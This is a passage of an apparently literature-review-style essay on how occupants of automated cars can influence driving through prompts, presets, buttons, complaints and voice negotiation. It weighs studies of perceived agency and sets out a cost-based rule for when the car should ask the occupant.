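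### A good fit or the act of choosing

*Adaptive Modeling of User Preferences for Self-Driving Behaviors* (2025) reports strong demand for customising automated cars in a survey of users in North America, but this doesn't show what people would gain from customisation. An occupant who sets the car to follow a cyclist at a generous distance might enjoy the ride because the distance suits them, or because they chose it. A car that correctly predicts their preferences would do just as well if only the fit matters, but it should still offer the choice if choosing has a value of its own.

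Basu, Haselberger, Vasile, Peng and their colleagues assigned every driving style in their experiments, so their results can show how well a style suited the participants but not how people choose one. The later analysis of the Leeds rides measured fit in the most detail, by comparing the car's movements with each participant's own driving on the same road. Comfort was higher when the car's speed and turning were closer to the participant's but lower when its abrupt sideways movements were closer, so copying the driver in every respect would have made the ride less comfortable. These similarities explained only 4% of the variation in comfort.

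Trende and colleagues reported more favourable results from a 2020 experiment with 36 people, who rated a personalised automated car higher for both trust and comfort than one that was not personalised. This is evidence that matching the driving to the occupant helps, but it doesn't show which parts of the driving have to match.

In the experiments by Trende and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, every participant adjusted the car, so the effect of choosing the settings can't be separated from the effect of a ride that suits the occupant better. The comparison between the two touchscreens comes closest to testing the effect of choosing. Ten of the 11 participants preferred the screen with more settings, and the average score for intending to use such a system rose from 3.28 to 4.00 out of 5. But the extra settings also let people match the driving more closely to their taste, and participants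 always used the detailed screen second, after practising with the simple one.

A better test would keep the driving identical and change only what people believe about it. Participants could adjust the car until they were satisfied, then return some weeks later for two rides with those settings. Before each ride, the researchers would tell them that the car was using either their own settings or the factory defaults. If people rated the ride they believed used their own settings higher, the difference would have to come from that belief. The hidden replays in the experiments by Basu and Haselberger suggest that the deception could work, since many participants didn't recognise even their own driving.

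## Comparing the two: preference and perceived agency

If occupants value choosing for its own sake, the timing of the choice may matter too. No published experiment appears to have had the same people ride once with prompts and once with presets, then report which they preferred and how much in control they felt. Researchers have compared prompts with manual driving or with a car that decides everything, and they have compared driving styles with each other. Any comparison of prompts and presets therefore has to rely on separate studies of each and on theories about what makes people feel in control.

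To isolate the effect of asking, the car in a direct test would also have to perform the same manoeuvres whether it asks or follows a preset. Otherwise, a car that asks about every cyclist might overtake more often than one on a relaxed setting, and people in a hurry would then prefer it for the time it saved. Participants should rate how much control they felt both after single manoeuvres and at the end of the ride, because a preset might give them little sense of control at any one moment but still leave them feeling that the car had driven the way they wanted.

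### A joystick for manoeuvres and following distance

The closest experiment gave people both kinds of influence in the same car. In *Adjustable Automation and Manoeuvre Control in Automated Driving*, Siebert, Radtke and colleagues (2019) put 42 people, recruited on a university campus and aged 22 on average, in a simulator with a small joystick between the front seats. Participants drove manually, rode in a fully automated car, and rode in an automated car that they could influence with the joystick. They could use it to start a lane change or an overtake, which is reactive control. They could also push or pull it to change the gap to the car ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, which is closer to a preset, although they did this while following another car and experienced the effect at once.

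A recorded voice announced each manoeuvre. In the joystick version, it told participants which manoeuvre to start, and in the fully automated version, it told them what the car was about to do. After each version, participants rated three statements on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean stronger agreement:

| Statement | Manual driving | Joystick | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was always in control of the situation." | 3.48 | 2.50 | 1.52 |
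| "I felt that I could always intervene in time." | 3.62 | 2.29 | 1.76 |
| "If an accident happens I am responsible." | 3.45 | 3.14 | 2.12 |

With the joystick, participants regained half of the sense of control they lost under full automation and about three quarters of the sense of responsibility. They felt almost as responsible for a possible accident as when driving, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But they did not feel significantly more able to intervene in time than in the fully automated car.

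Participants heard about each manoeuvre beforehand in both automated versions, so the joystick's advantage can't come from knowing what the car would do. It probably comes from having something to do. However, only the joystick version included scenes in which people adjusted the following gap, so the higher ratings could come from starting manoeuvres, from setting the gap or from both. The difference between starting manoeuvres and setting the gap is also the difference between the two models.

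Participants also had little to decide, because the voice told them which manoeuvre was appropriate. All of them used the joystick when instructed, but Siebert and colleagues say it is unclear how often people would use it unprompted. The researchers measured how much control participants felt they had but did not ask which version they preferred, so the experiment does not show how much control they wanted.

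Participants followed more closely with the joystick than when driving manually, whereas people who adjusted the car in Shah and colleagues' experiment chose larger gaps than they kept when driving themselves. Siebert and colleagues suggest that pedals make it hard to set a distance precisely, so people who braked too hard ended up far back and had no reason to close up again. The gaps each person chose with the joystick and when driving manually were only weakly correlated (0.25), so a preset copied from someone's manual following distance would often have differed from the gap they chose with the joystick.

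### What makes people feel that they caused something

Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, review the psychology behind such ratings. In the dominant account, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares the prediction with what happens. A driver who turns the wheel left expects the car to go left, and feels responsible for the movement when it does. If the car reacts late or goes somewhere else, the feeling weakens.

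This account is incomplete, because people can feel agency without acting. In one experiment that Wen and colleagues describe, participants felt some control over another person's movements after hearing instructions describing them in advance. People also feel strong agency when they reach an intended goal, even if they did not predict the movements along the way. Someone who shares control with a car can rarely predict its exact path, so Wen and colleagues suggest that the critical question may be whether the car's movement matches the person's intention.

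Acting, foreseeing the result and seeing it follow can therefore each contribute to perceived agency. A study on a real road suggests that foreseeing and seeing the result help even when people have nothing to do. In *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026), 36 passengers rode an automated shuttle through ordinary traffic for about eight minutes. Those who had a display of the shuttle's actions felt significantly more in control than those who did not, though the display presumably gave them no influence over the shuttle. They also enjoyed the ride more, so part of the effect may be that people in a good mood give higher ratings generally.

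*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* shows the importance of matching the car's intentions to the driver's. In the study, 24 drivers shared the steering with an automated system while overtaking. The more the driver and the system pushed against each other on the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers also said they felt less in control when the car resisted their input or seemed to intend something different. But the researchers had programmed the car to head for a motorcyclist on every automated drive, so some of these negative feelings may have come from the danger rather than the disagreement.

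In laboratory experiments, people also rate their agency lower as the delay between an action and its effect grows. Wen and colleagues warn that these ratings can mislead, because participants who notice several conditions tend to give each one a different score even when their sense of agency is the same. This tendency may have exaggerated the differences in the joystick experiment, where everyone tried all three versions. It is less of a concern in the shuttle study, where the researchers compared separate groups.

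Laboratory studies of agency also use very short time scales. In one standard method, researchers play a tone a quarter of a second after a key press and measure whether the two seem closer together in time than they were. These results provide little evidence about how much control an occupant feels over a driving style they picked three weeks ago.

### What this predicts for prompts and presets

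An occupant's answer to a prompt takes effect within seconds, whereas a preset may take effect weeks after the occupant chose it, and they may not notice the result. The table applies the three ingredients to the cyclist scene. The predictions in the last column are inferences from the psychology, since none of these studies measured them.

| What happens | Does the occupant act? | Do they foresee the result? | Do they see it follow? | Predicted feeling of agency |
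|---|---|---|---|---|
| They tap "overtake" and the car pulls out | Yes, seconds before | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| They tap "overtake" and the car refuses | Yes, seconds before | No | No | Weak |
| They ignore a veto prompt and the car overtakes | No | Yes, if they noticed the prompt | Yes, if they look up | Fairly weak |
| They chose "brisk" weeks ago and watch the car overtake | Yes, weeks before | Perhaps | Yes | Moderate at best |
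| They chose "brisk" weeks ago and are reading | Yes, weeks before | No | No | None for this manoeuvre |
| They switch to "brisk" behind the cyclist and the car pulls out | Yes, seconds before | Probably | Yes | Strong |

The last row suggests that timing matters more than whether the control is a prompt or a setting. An occupant who changes a setting during the ride and feels the car respond has much the same experience as one who answers a prompt. Participants in Trende and colleagues' study adjusted the car this way, and gave an average rating of 4.38 out of 5 when asked whether such controls would support the driver. This is encouraging, but it measures usefulness rather than agency.

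The evidence fits the prediction for reactive control reasonably well. People felt more in control with the joystick than under full automation, and participants in *Strong Together* felt more autonomous when they could tell the car to go than when they could only wait. The prediction for presets is untested, and it could be wrong if matching the occupant's intention matters more than timing, as Wen and colleagues suggest it may. A car that reliably hangs back from cyclists, as its occupant would, might feel like an extension of that person even though they chose the setting long ago.

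*Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, the study with 33 participants, looks instead at the moments when control passes between the driver and the car. A driver who takes over then steers, so a change in their sense of agency would not show how making a choice alone affects an occupant's. But the study's separate ratings of agency and agreement would also suit a comparison of prompts and presets, since an occupant can agree entirely with an overtake and still feel that they had no part in it.

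Feeling in control also differs from having influence. Suppose a month of commuting involves 500 tactical choices. The car asks the occupant about 10 of them, and a "brisk" setting changes what the car does in 60 of the others. The setting affects six times as many choices as the answers could, but the occupant may remember only the answers. A designer who relied on ratings of perceived agency would then conclude that the prompts gave people more control.

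A car could make the effects of a preset easier to notice by showing a short message such as "Staying behind, as you chose". The shuttle results suggest this might help, because it would let the occupant foresee the manoeuvre and connect it with their own decision. A silent on-screen message would interrupt less than a question, although an occupant who is reading would miss it.

### What people say they want

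People do not always prefer the version that gives them the strongest sense of agency. In *Strong Together*, participants felt most autonomous when they could drive, yet they ranked that version about the same as the one with "Go" and "Stop" buttons. Preference therefore has to be measured separately, and most existing evidence on it comes from asking people about cars they have not ridden in.

Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 people with driving licences, nearly all living in Germany, how independently a car should perform 14 functions. The scale ran from 0, where the person does everything, to 4, where the car acts without asking. At 1 the car makes suggestions, at 2 it acts if the person approves, and at 3 it acts unless the person objects. These were some of the average answers:

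- giving a weather update: 2.77;
- adapting the interior lighting: 2.48;
- changing the driving mode: 1.73;
- selecting a parking space: 1.71;
- overtaking the vehicle ahead: 1.48;
- starting a film: 0.53.

The scores show at most that people want a say in both overtaking and changes of driving mode. For overtaking, the average falls between a suggestion and a request for approval. This does not establish that people prefer prompts to presets, because the scale had no option for a car that acts by itself on settings the person chose earlier. Someone who wanted that would have had to pick 4, along with people happy to leave everything to the car. The low score for changing the driving mode also suggests that people want to choose their driving style themselves, which supports presets just as much.

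Zepf and colleagues deliberately gave participants no context, so some may have pictured a car they were driving and others a robotaxi. Danger alone also can't explain the low scores, since a film starting by itself is harmless and scored lowest. People may want to make their own choices about anything that depends on their mood. The researchers found that a function's characteristics, such as its safety risk, helped to rank functions by how independently people would let them act, but that predictions for individual users remained uncertain.

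In *Driving Together*, Peintner, Malve and colleagues (2025) identified situations suitable for cooperation in a study with 16 people, then had 15 others experience them in an automated vehicle with an interface for influencing it. Most wanted to cooperate with the car, but how strongly depended on the situation. The researchers conclude that cooperation improved the experience by meeting psychological needs for autonomy, competence, security and relatedness (a sense of connection with others).

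A car can help meet the need for relatedness because, as Peintner and colleagues point out, courtesy towards other road users is part of driving. A driver may let someone out of a side road because they seem to have been waiting a long time. That would be hard to put into a preset, but an occupant can do it easily if the car lets them intervene. The variation between situations also counts against a single setting for everything, though not against settings that differ by situation. The study had only 15 participants and no preset for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have been just as satisfied with a car they had set up well.

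*Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) explores what blind and low-vision passengers want from fully automated cars. For them, control meant taking part more than operating the car, especially by being asked about strategic decisions. Such decisions include which route to take, but not whether to pass a cyclist. A prompt about the road would not be useful to a passenger who can't see the oncoming lane, but they could still answer one about whether they are in a hurry.

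In one comparison from outside driving, more people preferred settings than access at triggered moments. Among people who wanted influence over the instructions that a chatbot follows, 46.5% favoured access in the settings and 22.1% favoured access when something in the conversation called for it.

The chatbot figures may not carry over to cars. A chatbot's instructions are general rules, so a settings page is a natural place for them, whereas passing a particular cyclist is a single decision. Someone who changes a chatbot's settings can see the effect in the next reply and try again if they dislike it. An occupant may wait days for the next cyclist and can't undo an overtake. They also physically feel the manoeuvre and may be frightened by it, which could make them keener to have a say at the time. On the other hand, a car makes many more decisions in an hour than most people would want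 to discuss, and the occupant has limited time to answer its questions. Some of these differences favour asking during the drive and others favour presets, so the chatbot figures don't show which option car occupants would prefer.

### An option to step in

Occupants might feel more at ease knowing they can intervene, even if they rarely do. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti (2025) tested optional buttons with 36 people in virtual reality. An "Inform" button made the car more cautious for seven seconds, or started it moving slowly if it was stopped. An "Intervene" button overruled the car, stopping it if it was moving and making it drive on if it was stopped.

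All 36 participants took three rides in the same order. The first had no buttons, the second had buttons, and the third added explanations such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead". Of the participants, 32 found the third ride the least uncomfortable. One of them said, "The fact that I had the option to intervene gave me peace of mind".

That participant hardly used the buttons, but most people did. Across both groups in the thesis, participants averaged about seven presses in the final ten-minute ride, which contained five events that might have prompted one. The experiment therefore shows that people like having buttons they use, but only a few comments address the value of having buttons without using them.

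The study also can't show that the buttons increased trust, although the thesis presents this as a finding. Avgousti measured trust only after the third ride, when everyone had buttons. The 17 participants who spoke positively about the buttons trusted the car more than the other 19 (5.03 against 4.35 out of 7). But people who were already comfortable with automation also trusted the car more, and they may have been more inclined to like the buttons.

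The second ride is more revealing. Twelve of the 36 participants preferred having no buttons at all to having buttons without explanations. One said that control without explanations was stressful "because I feel like I HAVE to intervene". This fits the idea that acting adds little to agency when people can't foresee what the car will do. An occupant who doesn't know whether the car has seen a cyclist may feel that having a stop button obliges them to keep watch. A simpler explanation is that the instructions and the risk of a collision made the second ride less relaxing. Avgousti had asked participants to press the buttons as often as possible on that ride to learn how they worked, and pressing them too often could cause a minor collision.

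Giving drivers more information can also reduce their wish to take over, at least in some situations. *Information vs situation* (2025) reports in full an online study of 206 drivers; early results appeared in *I don't like things where I do not have control*. Participants saw pictures of two journeys and chose what they would do at each point, from letting the car continue to taking the wheel. Half saw only a navigation display and the speed, while the others also saw all the data the car was processing and what it recommended.

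In one journey, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no apparent reason, before a school came into view. Participants with the detailed display were more comfortable at that moment, trusted the car more and left more of the driving to it. In the other journey, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway. The detailed display again increased trust, but it did not make participants more willing to leave the driving to the car. An explanation may remove the wish to intervene when people are puzzled, but not when they can see a danger.

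The effects were fairly small. The largest difference between the displays was in comfort during the unexplained slowdown. A randomly chosen participant from the group with more information would be more comfortable than one from the other group about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers varied only the information, and every participant could choose to take over, so the study doesn't show how much having that option mattered. Some comments suggest it did matter. One participant accepted that the car was behaving correctly but wrote, "I would be happier that I can take over if necessary". Another planned to let the car drive once they had tested it enough, so the need for such an option may fade with experience.

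An unused settings menu might reassure people in a similar way. The strong demand for customisation in *Adaptive Modeling of User Preferences for Self-Driving Behaviors* could come partly from people who want the option but would leave the defaults alone. A simple experiment could test this by giving some occupants a menu and others an otherwise identical car without one, then comparing only those who never changed a setting with similar people who had no menu.

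### Controls that change nothing

Unlike an unused stop button, a placebo control would not work if someone used it. The joystick in the experiment by Siebert and colleagues was partly a placebo, because participants decided when a manoeuvre began but not which manoeuvre it was. The researchers told them that the joystick translated different movements into different manoeuvres, but any movement started the manoeuvre planned for that scene.

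They still felt more in control, which suggests that a control may not have to offer a real choice to have this effect. The evidence is limited because the ratings also covered the scenes in which the joystick did set the following gap. The researchers also had no fully working joystick for comparison and didn't establish whether anyone saw through the deception. Someone who followed the spoken instructions would have had no reason to suspect it, because the car changed lanes after they pushed the joystick.

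A working control can also make no difference. An occupant who makes the car slightly less patient may still wait behind the same cyclist, because the change is too small to alter the car's decision. One who answers "stay behind" gets the same result the fallback would have given. Neither control is a placebo, since a larger change or a different answer would have changed the result, but the occupant usually can't tell either one from a control that isn't connected to anything.

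A designer might argue that a placebo control makes a nervous passenger feel better and lets the car, which may be the better judge, drive without interference. If people enjoy the feeling of control itself, an illusion would provide it without risk.

But the joystick results suggest that the illusion may be harmful. Participants felt much more responsible for a possible accident with the joystick than without it. Some of that may have come from setting the following gap, which they did control, but otherwise they could only start manoeuvres that were already planned. A passenger with a fake control could blame themselves for a crash they couldn't have prevented. Siebert and colleagues also worry that people might reach for such a device in an emergency, expecting it to help avoid a collision. Their participants apparently didn't see the joystick that way, since they felt hardly more able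 to intervene in time with it. A placebo stop button would be worse, because people would expect it to let them intervene in time.

Occupants who discovered one fake control would have reason to doubt the real ones. Even with working buttons, one of Avgousti's participants was "sometimes unsure if pressing a button would really change anything". Perceived control is most useful when it matches actual control, just as trust is when it matches reliability. An occupant who overestimates their influence may watch the road needlessly or rely on a button that can't help them. Placebo controls therefore seem unacceptable in a car, even if they make the ride more pleasant.

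The objection doesn't apply to things that make people feel involved without misleading them. One participant in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* would rather sit in the driver's seat of a self-driving car, and another imagined a steering wheel that simulated driving through tactile feedback. Both understood that this would be for the experience. The wheel would still have to be obviously inactive to anyone else who sat there.

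A car with working controls should also explain when it can't do what the occupant asks. Stampf, Colley and colleagues surveyed 50 people about conflicts in which technical, legal or design limits prevent an automated car from following a passenger's wishes, then studied ways of handling these conflicts with 14 people in virtual reality. If the car explains that it can't overtake because a van is coming the other way, the occupant at least knows that the button works.

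## When to ask and when to follow a setting

A car with presets can still occasionally ask the occupant what to do. If it never asks, it will sometimes do what the occupant doesn't want, but asking every time would often interrupt people with questions their settings already answer. The designer therefore has to decide which encounters with cyclists the car should ask about.

### A rule for asking

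Suppose the car has caught up with the cyclist and the occupant's setting tells it to stay behind. Whether it should ask first depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the setting already gives the occupant what they want;
- *L*, the loss to the occupant if it doesn't;
- *c*, the cost of the prompt, mainly the interruption;
- *q*, the probability that an answer arrives within the time budget;
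- *e*, the probability that an answer is wrong, meaning that it differs from what the occupant would want after a proper look at the situation.

If the car follows the setting without asking, the average loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the occupant pays *c* whatever happens. An answer comes in time with probability *q* and is wrong with probability *e*, which adds *qeL*. If no answer comes, the car falls back on the setting, which adds (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*L*. The total is:

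average loss when asking = *c* + *qeL* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*L*.

Asking pays when this total is less than (1 − *p*)*L*. Subtracting (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*L* from both sides leaves *c* + *qeL* < *q*(1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to:

*q*(1 − *p* − *e*)*L* > *c*.

Asking the occupant can help only if their answers are wrong less often than the setting is. If both are wrong 5% of the time, asking has no benefit, even if the prompt takes no time or attention.

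For illustration, let *L* be 10, *c* 1, *q* 0.8 and *e* 0.05. Asking then pays if 8 × (0.95 − *p*) is more than 1, so *p* must be below 0.825. The car should ask if the setting suits the occupant seven times out of ten, but not if it suits them nine times out of ten. The next table changes one or two of these illustrative numbers at a time:

| Situation | Changed values | Ask only if *p* is below |
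|---|---|---|
| Starting example | None | 0.825 |
| The occupant is absorbed in a film | *c* = 4 | 0.45 |
| The choice hardly matters | *L* = 2 | 0.325 |
| Many answers come too late | *q* = 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Answers are late and hurried | *q* = 0.4, *e* = 0.2 | 0.55 |

The last row is the most realistic version of a short time budget, because people in a hurry make more mistakes and miss more prompts. The burden of a prompt, *c*, also changes during a ride. Hamid and colleagues designed their experiment assuming that an interruption disrupts passengers least while they watch the road and most while they watch a video. If so, a car that uses one value of *c* for the whole journey will ask at some bad moments.

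A high acceptance rate can be a sign that the car is asking too often. *ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier road experiment in which drivers accepted 95% of a car's suggestions to change the route. If all those drivers wanted the change, a setting that made it automatically would have a *p* of 0.95, and asking with an error rate of 5% would gain nothing. But some drivers may have accepted because it was easier than refusing, in which case *p* is below 0.95.

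### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Similar reasoning appears in older work on office software. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. It compared the expected values of acting and not acting, which are equal at some threshold probability. In practice, LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

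A car that estimates the occupant's wishes could divide its decisions the same way. With the starting numbers, it would overtake if the estimated probability that the occupant wanted to overtake was above 82.5%, stay behind if the probability was below 17.5%, and ask the occupant if it was in between.

Mistakes mattered less in LookOut than they do in a car, because a user could close an unwanted calendar window but an occupant can't undo an overtake. LookOut also waited longer for an answer when it calculated that the user probably wanted help, and withdrew politely if none came. A car approaching a bend can't extend the wait, but it can follow Horvitz's suggestion to do less when uncertain by waiting behind the cyclist.

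### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each prompt as if it were the first. If the burden of each prompt on a journey is 0.5 higher than that of the one before, the threshold falls from 0.825 for the first to 0.70 for the third and 0.575 for the fifth. A car that asks whenever the rule allows could use up the occupant's patience on the first few cyclists, leaving none for a more important choice. It would do better to hold back some early questions, but to do that it has to predict what will happen on the rest of the journey.

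The rule also assigns the same loss to every mistake. If the car wrongly stays behind, the occupant loses a minute, but tapping "overtake" by mistake may frighten them, so a wrong answer can do much more harm than the wrong setting it replaced. Some occupants may also value being asked. For them, *c* could be close to zero or even negative, and the car should then ask more often than someone who only counted interruptions would expect.

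The rule applies only to the occupant's wishes, not to questions of fact. When deciding whether the oncoming lane is clear, for example, the car shouldn't weigh the risk of a collision against the annoyance of interrupting the occupant. Even for wishes, a designer would have trouble assigning values, because the experiments on prompts didn't measure the loss from an unwanted manoeuvre and the burden of a question on the same scale. The rule is therefore more useful for judging whether a design should favour asking or following a setting than for calculating a precise threshold.

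### A setting for when to ask

The simplest combined design lets occupants choose beforehand which decisions the car asks them about. Someone could tell the car to ask before overtaking but to pick parking spaces by itself. This spares them questions they don't care about, and a passenger who wants to sleep can switch the questions off.

The survey of 126 people by Zepf and colleagues suggests why a designer can't make this choice for everyone. Differences between the 14 functions, such as overtaking and adjusting the lights, accounted for 20% of the variation in how much independence people wanted. Another 20% came from some people wanting more independence than others across all functions. The remaining 60% came from individual tastes about particular functions, mixed with noise. A single slider from "ask me often" to "ask me rarely" would therefore miss much of what people want, and so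 would a fixed list of functions that need approval. How much they would miss is unclear, because each person rated each function only once, which makes it impossible to separate stable tastes from careless answers.

Zepf and colleagues also trained models to predict the answers from features of each function, such as how risky or private people considered it. The best model scored 42% on a combined measure of missed and false predictions, while predicting every level for every function would have scored 37%. A model given only the name of the function did about as well as the best one. But when they left out a function and predicted its average from the other 13, the predicted averages ranked the functions in roughly the right order, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.73. These predictions are good enough to set a sensible default, which individuals would then have to correct.

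The defaults should probably favour approval over a veto, even though a veto would save people the trouble of answering. Participants could tick more than one level for each function, and they ticked "the car acts if I approve" 534 times and "the car acts unless I object" 258 times. They were imagining the functions in a questionnaire, so their preferences may differ in a real car.

People can rate what the car does and let software find the setting, instead of choosing it from a menu. Susak and colleagues tested this with 19 people, who drove a simulated car in virtual reality while a voice assistant dealt with a change of route. After each drive, participants rated how mentally demanding, predictable and useful the assistant had been. An optimisation program then chose the next version, varying the volume of the alert, the visibility of a symbol and the glow of the interior lighting. In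 one condition, the program also varied how independently the assistant acted, from giving no support to acting by itself. In the other, the researchers fixed this level according to how proactive each participant's personality was.

Ratings improved over time both when the level of independence was tuned and when it stayed fixed, so this is weak evidence for tuning it. Some of the improvement may have come from repeating the same drive. The participants were also steering, so they had different reasons to dislike an interruption than a passenger reading a book would.

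A setting for when to ask, whether it comes from a menu or from ratings, can fail like other presets in situations the occupant didn't foresee. Someone who switches off questions about overtaking because the ones about cyclists bore them also won't be asked about a slow tractor that could hold them up for half an hour. A car could reduce this problem by treating "ask me rarely" as a higher penalty per prompt, *c*, instead of a ban. If the setting raises *c* from 1 to 3, the threshold for an ordinary cyclist drops to 0.575. For the tractor, with an *L* of 40, it is still 0.86, so the car would sometimes ask about the tractor when it wouldn't ask about a cyclist.

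### When an answer becomes a setting

After the occupant taps "stay behind", the car could stay behind later cyclists without asking again. Occupants would then not have to answer the same question every day, which is the most obvious complaint about prompts. They would also have chosen the setting while looking at a real cyclist rather than at a menu.

A question is more often worth asking if the car can reuse the answer. Suppose the current setting is right 90% of the time. With the starting numbers, a question about a single cyclist gains 0.8 × (1 − 0.9 − 0.05) × 10 = 0.4 on average, which is less than the 1 subtracted for asking, so the car shouldn't ask. But if the answer also applies to the next two cyclists, the gain triples to 1.2 and the car should ask. It may therefore make sense for the car to ask more in the first week than in the tenth.

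By the same arithmetic, reusing a hurried answer can leave the occupant worse off. If the occupant has two seconds to look up and decide, *e* might be 0.15 rather than 0.05. Each use of the answer then leaves them 0.4 points worse off on average, or 8 points after 20 cyclists, and the original prompt adds to that loss. If the answer was wrong, the car repeats the mistake with every cyclist instead of making it once, and the occupant may not remember having caused it.

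One answer is weak evidence. In the earlier example of estimating weights from choices, a single choice raised the probability of the right weight only from 50% to 62%. It would be safer for the car to adjust its estimate slightly after each answer and propose a lasting rule only once the answers agree. It could propose the rule when parked, for instance by telling the occupant that they stayed behind four cyclists that week and asking whether to make that the setting. With no time limit, the occupant can think about cyclists in general, which they weren't doing when they tapped the screen during the drive.

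*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) presents a mathematical model of a gradual approach, in which a machine can operate at several levels of autonomy and learns from human feedback which level suits each situation. It tries a new level only under restrictions and with a person available. The researchers prove that, under standard assumptions, the system ends up at the right level regardless of what it assumed at the start. Their simulations of a campus delivery robot and an automated car gave consistent results, but they left trials with people in a prototype vehicle for later.

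According to the proof, later feedback will outweigh one bad answer. But this result holds only after enough feedback, and an occupant who meets two cyclists a month may not give that much while they own the car.

The car also has to recognise which situations are alike. Suppose the occupant approves overtaking on dry roads and refuses in the rain. If the car's model of the situation doesn't include the weather, the answers will look random, and more feedback won't help. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2020) describes a system that uses the feedback to find missing features and add them to the model, which makes it better at predicting when a person will step in. A car could then learn a rule about cyclists in the rain rather than one about all cyclists. It would need answers from both wet and dry weather to find that distinction, so it must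 keep asking until it has both.

### Learning from complaints

A car can also start with default settings and change them only when the occupant complains. Occupants who are happy with the ride then don't have to answer any questions. Complaining is also easier than setting weights, because an occupant can say that the road is too bumpy without knowing how much a minute is worth to them.

The route experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with 20 participants, worked this way. After a complaint, a search program looked for new weights for journey time, scenery and road surface with three goals in mind:

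- the weights should stay close to the old ones, because preferences usually change in small steps;
- the best route under the new weights should avoid the place the person complained about;
- the weight of the thing they complained about should rise, typically by at least 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second goal counted far more than the other two. In the cyclist example, the equivalent would be to raise the delay weight just enough that the car overtakes next time.

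Participants made 20 complaints about the first map, 11 about the second and 2 about the third. The researchers then compared two routes for each participant on the third map, one based on the preferences they stated at the start and one based on weights inferred from their complaints. The routes were the same for 17 of the 20 participants. Of the other three, one was equally happy with both, one preferred the inferred route and one complained about the route based on their stated preferences.

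Zhang and colleagues take the three disagreements as a sign that people can't always describe what they want. But the 17 agreements also suggest that a few questions at the start would have done nearly as well as two rounds of complaints. The stated preferences clearly failed only two of the 20 participants. If that rate held more widely, *p* would be about 0.9 for a setting based on stated preferences, and with the starting numbers the car shouldn't ask about the route again. However, participants had watched a sample video before stating their preferences, which someone filling in a menu at home would not have done.

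All 20 also agreed that the recommended routes increasingly satisfied them. The wording invited that answer, so the fall in complaints is better evidence.

Complaints may take a long time to produce stable settings if people are less consistent than simulated passengers. In the simulations by Mo and colleagues, the weights for modelled passengers had almost stopped changing after 32 updates. The biggest average change in the last three updates was 0.030, counting all the weights together. One modelled passenger ended up with 87% to 98% of the adjustable weight on speed, whatever their susceptibility to motion sickness. Simulated passengers react by a fixed formula, but most people in the route experiment changed their stated preferences along the way, so a real occupant could still be changing their mind after 32 rounds of feedback.

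The main drawback is that the occupant has to go through a bad experience before the car learns anything. That is acceptable for a minute stuck behind a cyclist, but not for a terrifying overtake. Silence is also ambiguous, because an occupant who says nothing may be content, asleep or resigned. Even a complaint may not identify the problem, since "I didn't like that" after an overtake could refer to the gap, the speed, the swerve or the decision to overtake. Zhang and colleagues allowed this kind of general complaint but could only use it to avoid the same road, which wouldn't solve a problem with overtaking cyclists because the car will meet them on other roads.

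They also suggest that the system should learn to tell "slightly noisy" from "extremely noisy". The car could then ask a follow-up question only after strong complaints. The occupant has already interrupted whatever they were doing to complain, so the question disturbs them less than usual and *c* is low.

### Guiding and negotiating by voice

Speech lets occupants express wishes that no button or menu offers. While following a cyclist, they can say "a bit further back", which is both an instruction for now and evidence of what they will want behind the next cyclist. In *Guiding preferred driving style using voice in autonomous vehicles*, Kim, Park and Lim (2021) had people on real roads tell a car with a hidden human operator how they wanted it to drive. Zhang and colleagues count this study among several that assume people understand their own preferences and can express them mathematically.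 That criticism applies more to sliders than to speech, because someone can ask the car to hang back without naming a distance. The car still has to turn "a bit" into metres and work out whether the request should apply to later journeys.

A conversation becomes a negotiation when the car can't do what the occupant asks. For *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction*, Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024) first asked 50 people about disagreements between drivers and passengers in ordinary cars. They identified 157 conflicts, most of which arose because the driver and passenger judged a risk differently, for example over speed, following distance, braking or overtaking. Passengers often responded by trying to negotiate. Many of these conflicts would still occur with a good preset, because a passenger who thinks the car is too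 close to a cyclist doesn't regard the distance as a matter of preference.

The researchers then put 14 people in a virtual-reality car with no steering wheel and gave them three minutes to reach a bakery before it closed. The car kept to the speed limit and would arrive two minutes late. Each participant took the trip six times. On one trip, the car silently refused requests. On the others, a voice assistant built on the language model GPT-4 Turbo handled the conflict by being transparent, dismissive, distracting or motivating, or by appealing to social norms. The assistant adapted to what eight of the participants said and kept repeating its first reply to the other six.

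Explaining a refusal reduced frustration, which averaged 16.4 out of 21 when the car refused in silence and 10.0 with the transparent assistant. People also found the adaptive assistant more satisfying than the repetitive one, though its average was slightly negative on a scale from −2 to 2 (−0.36, compared with −1.28). People responded about as well to distraction, such as music, as to transparency. That result comes from a small group, and an occupant who noticed the distraction might not accept it a second time.

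Most participants still wanted to take over, 13 of the 14 after the silent refusal and 10 after the transparent conversation. Participants also tried to get round the limit. One claimed an emergency, another said the sign showed a higher speed, and five bargained for a few kilometres per hour more. A car that learned from such conversations could end up with settings based on claims people invented to win an argument. Jansen (2026), in *From Human Negotiation to Agent Negotiation*, proposes separating the way the car talks from what it is allowed to do, so that an occupant's arguing could change only the way it talks.

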